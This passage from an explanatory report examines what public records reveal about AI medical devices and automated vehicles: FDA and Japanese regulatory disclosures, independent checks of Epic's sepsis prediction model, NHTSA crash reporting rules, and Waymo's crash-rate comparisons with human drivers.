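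The paper's title overstates its evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they may have undercounted, because they took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages, which might not mention every trial, and couldn't open every summary. Their method also explains an apparent conflict with Lin and colleagues, who found peer-reviewed research on 272 of 691 devices. Lin's team searched by device and manufacturer and accepted any paper that analysed the device's performance, whereas the twelve publications had to belong to a registered trial.

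Even so, Lin and colleagues got a similar result from a different search, finding patient outcomes in only three of the summaries they read. The shortage is probably real, though not every device needs a trial that measures patient outcomes. A program that measures the size of a heart chamber faster than a technician, for example, mainly has to measure it correctly. The survey by Abulibdeh and colleagues also doesn't show that AI devices are worse than others, because it didn't include devices without AI for comparison.

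### Package inserts in Japan

Similar gaps exist in Japan, where companies must supply a package insert with essential information about each device. In *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026) read the inserts for all 20 AI radiology products that the Japanese regulator had approved by the end of 2024. None gave the age, sex and ethnicity or nationality of the test patients, and 16 gave only the number of cases. None gave results by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital.

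One of the products, which resembles the chest-scan program, looks for collapsed lungs, nodules and cloudy patches on chest X-rays. Its maker tested it on 267 images, 72 of them abnormal. At one alarm threshold, it found 65 of the 72 (90.3%, with a confidence interval of about 81% to 96%). The review lists no separate count for collapsed lungs. If only ten of the 72 images showed a collapsed lung, the program could have missed seven of those ten and still reached 90.3%.

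The inserts contain some useful figures. A program for breast ultrasound found every case with a lesion, but it also wrongly flagged 97.8% of the cases without one (a specificity of 2.2%). Three inserts gave results by equipment manufacturer. One lung nodule program produced 1.3 false alarms per patient on one make of scanner and 2.9 on another, which a hospital would want to know before buying.

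Kikuchi and colleagues read only the inserts, and they point out that the regulator's review reports, company papers and research articles may contain more.

### What the surveys can't show about regulators

Regulators also see confidential files, which may contain much of what the public documents lack. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may omit data that manufacturers sent to the FDA. Abulibdeh and colleagues likewise write that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean that the regulator did its job badly. The 95.5% figure is therefore the share of devices for which the public can't see the patients' demographics. These surveys don't show how many of the 691 devices the FDA cleared without seeing that information.

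This objection doesn't apply to the 218 devices whose public documents state that there was no clinical performance study, since their confidential files presumably don't contain one either. The FDA may still have had good reasons to accept laboratory tests, for instance when a manufacturer made a small change to a scanner that was already cleared. But a hospital that assumes every cleared device was tested on patients will sometimes be wrong.

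Hospitals and outside auditors can't use evidence they can't see, however good it is. In Zhao's proposed terms for audit verdicts, most claims about these devices are undecidable from public records, not contradicted by them. Before signing a contract, a hospital can ask the manufacturer for the number of test patients by age, sex, site and equipment, under a duty of confidentiality if necessary. It can also run the device on its own past cases. An outside auditor needs a contract or a hospital's cooperation to do either.

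Manufacturers could close part of the gap by publishing how many test patients were over 70 and how many of those patients' cases the device found. This would reveal very little about how the device works.

### An outside check of a sepsis alarm

Hospitals with good records can check a product without the manufacturer's files. The best-known example involves Epic's model for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic released the model in 2018, and more than half of US hospitals and health systems used the company's records software in 2021. The model computes a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

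Researchers at the University of Michigan published their check of this model in 2021. It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model had already calculated its scores during normal care, so the researchers needed only a separate way to decide who had sepsis. They used criteria based on official surveillance rules, diagnosis codes and signs of organ damage.

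Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's information sheet listed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The Michigan team measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays (18%), and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

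Doctors already knew about many of those cases. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said they were getting too many.

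Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each case from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out scores from after that moment. Both figures could be correct, but only the lower one measures whether the model gives doctors an early warning.

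A later study shows how much the timing matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how researchers scored the same model three ways on about 77,000 patients.

| Predictions included | How often a patient with sepsis got the higher score |
|---|---|
| All those made during the stay | 87% |
| Only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
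| Only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The researchers suspect that the model picked up signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered. This would be the same kind of leakage as when a model identifies a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it.

Results from one hospital may not hold elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of an Epic model and found an AUC of 0.65 (interval 0.61 to 0.70). In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, all below the range Epic claimed.

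These findings describe the first version of the model. In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt version that hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reports. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems. The new model's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

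The improvement is large, but a hospital still can't rely on a general figure. To find 60% of cases, one system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The model also can't score patients reliably in their first hour unless they have had a blood count, so the researchers left out those who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, that removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the share found falls from 60% to about 42% there, and to between 48% and 54% at the other three systems.

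The definition of sepsis in this study also counts only patients whom doctors treated for an infection. It therefore leaves out cases that everyone missed, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order antibiotics could help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues found no rise in the sepsis rate after the new model arrived, which suggests this effect was small. They didn't study whether the alerts saved lives.

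Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### What US crash reports make public

Outsiders can learn more about failures of automated cars than about failures of medical devices, because federal rules require companies to report crashes on a standard form. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been in force since 16 June 2025 and covers two kinds of system. Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 systems steer and control speed, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. A crash counts if the system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds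 before it.

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or an air bag opened | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Only damage, probably above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
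| Only smaller damage, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |

NHTSA intends to publish everything on the form except three entries, which a company may ask it to keep confidential. Each of the three could matter to an auditor:

- Without the version of the driving system, outsiders can't tell whether crashes became more common after an update.
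- Without the entry on whether the car was within its operational design domain, they can't tell whether the system failed in conditions it was built for or was running where it shouldn't have been.
- Without the full written account, they have to reconstruct the crash from the form's fixed fields.

Companies have to justify each request to withhold information, and NHTSA can refuse. In the written account, they have to mark the words they want to withhold. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, still objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that companies can hide critical details this way. The first two entries look particularly hard to defend as secrets, since a version name reveals little about how the software works.

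The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow, as Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* explains, so a fall in Level 2 reports after that date wouldn't show that the systems had improved. Companies also have to report only the crashes they hear about. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may file more reports than a rival whose cars don't, even if both have the same number of crashes.

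The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drove. Ten crashes in a month would be alarming for a fleet that covered 100,000 miles and impressive for one that covered 100 million.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage and has used it to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews these comparisons. The latest peer-reviewed one for which it gives a mileage appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. In it, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo cover 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sort the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes that involved no other vehicle were also significantly less frequent.

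In an earlier version, over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers over the same distance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the benchmark, which uses police crash records and corrects them for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. The table shows how much of such a comparison an outsider can check.

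| Part of the comparison | Source | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crashes | Reports to NHTSA | Recount them, but not find crashes that Waymo left out |
| Waymo's miles | Waymo | Use the totals, but not compare them with the cars' logs |
| Human crashes | Police records | Recount them for the same areas and roads |
| Correction for unreported human crashes | Estimates from other research | Repeat the calculation with a different estimate |

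Waymo's mileage is the part of the result that depends most on trust, but only a very large error would overturn the finding. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the 80% reduction would shrink to 78%. The reduction would disappear only if the company had reported five times the true distance.

The correction for unreported crashes affects the result more. Suppose police record two injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a company's automated cars have 0.6, a reduction of 70%. If police never hear about a third of human drivers' injury crashes, the true human rate is three per million miles and the reduction is 80%. Some correction is fair, because Waymo has to report many crashes that an ordinary driver would settle privately. An auditor should ask for the result with and without the correction.

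*Where ADS Crashes Differ* offers a check that doesn't need Waymo's mileage. It uses public reports from every company with driverless cars and compares the mix of crash types with the mix among human drivers. If a company's total crash rate halves and its rate at intersections falls by 90%, the share of its crashes at intersections must also fall, for example from 30% to 6%. The paper finds that this method and the mileage-based one show differences in the same direction. But the mix alone can't show that driverless cars crash less, because the share at intersections would also fall if every other kind of crash became more common.

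Insurance claims provide a third kind of evidence. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Compared with recent car models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims don't depend on whether the police wrote a report, so they avoid one weakness of the other comparison. But outsiders can't inspect the claims, and the first of these insurance studies shares two authors with the 56.7-million-mile paper.

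Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate. They are much weaker evidence about deaths because, at the national rate, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles and about two in the 200 million miles that Waymo had reported by February 2026. The results also combine many software versions, and they don't show how the cars would do in a city with heavy snow.

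None of these comparisons is an audit. Peer reviewers normally judge a paper's methods without seeing the company's logs. An auditor would need the distance each car recorded and every impact its sensors detected. The auditor could then draw a random sample of those impacts, decide which ones Waymo had to report, and check whether those are in NHTSA's files.
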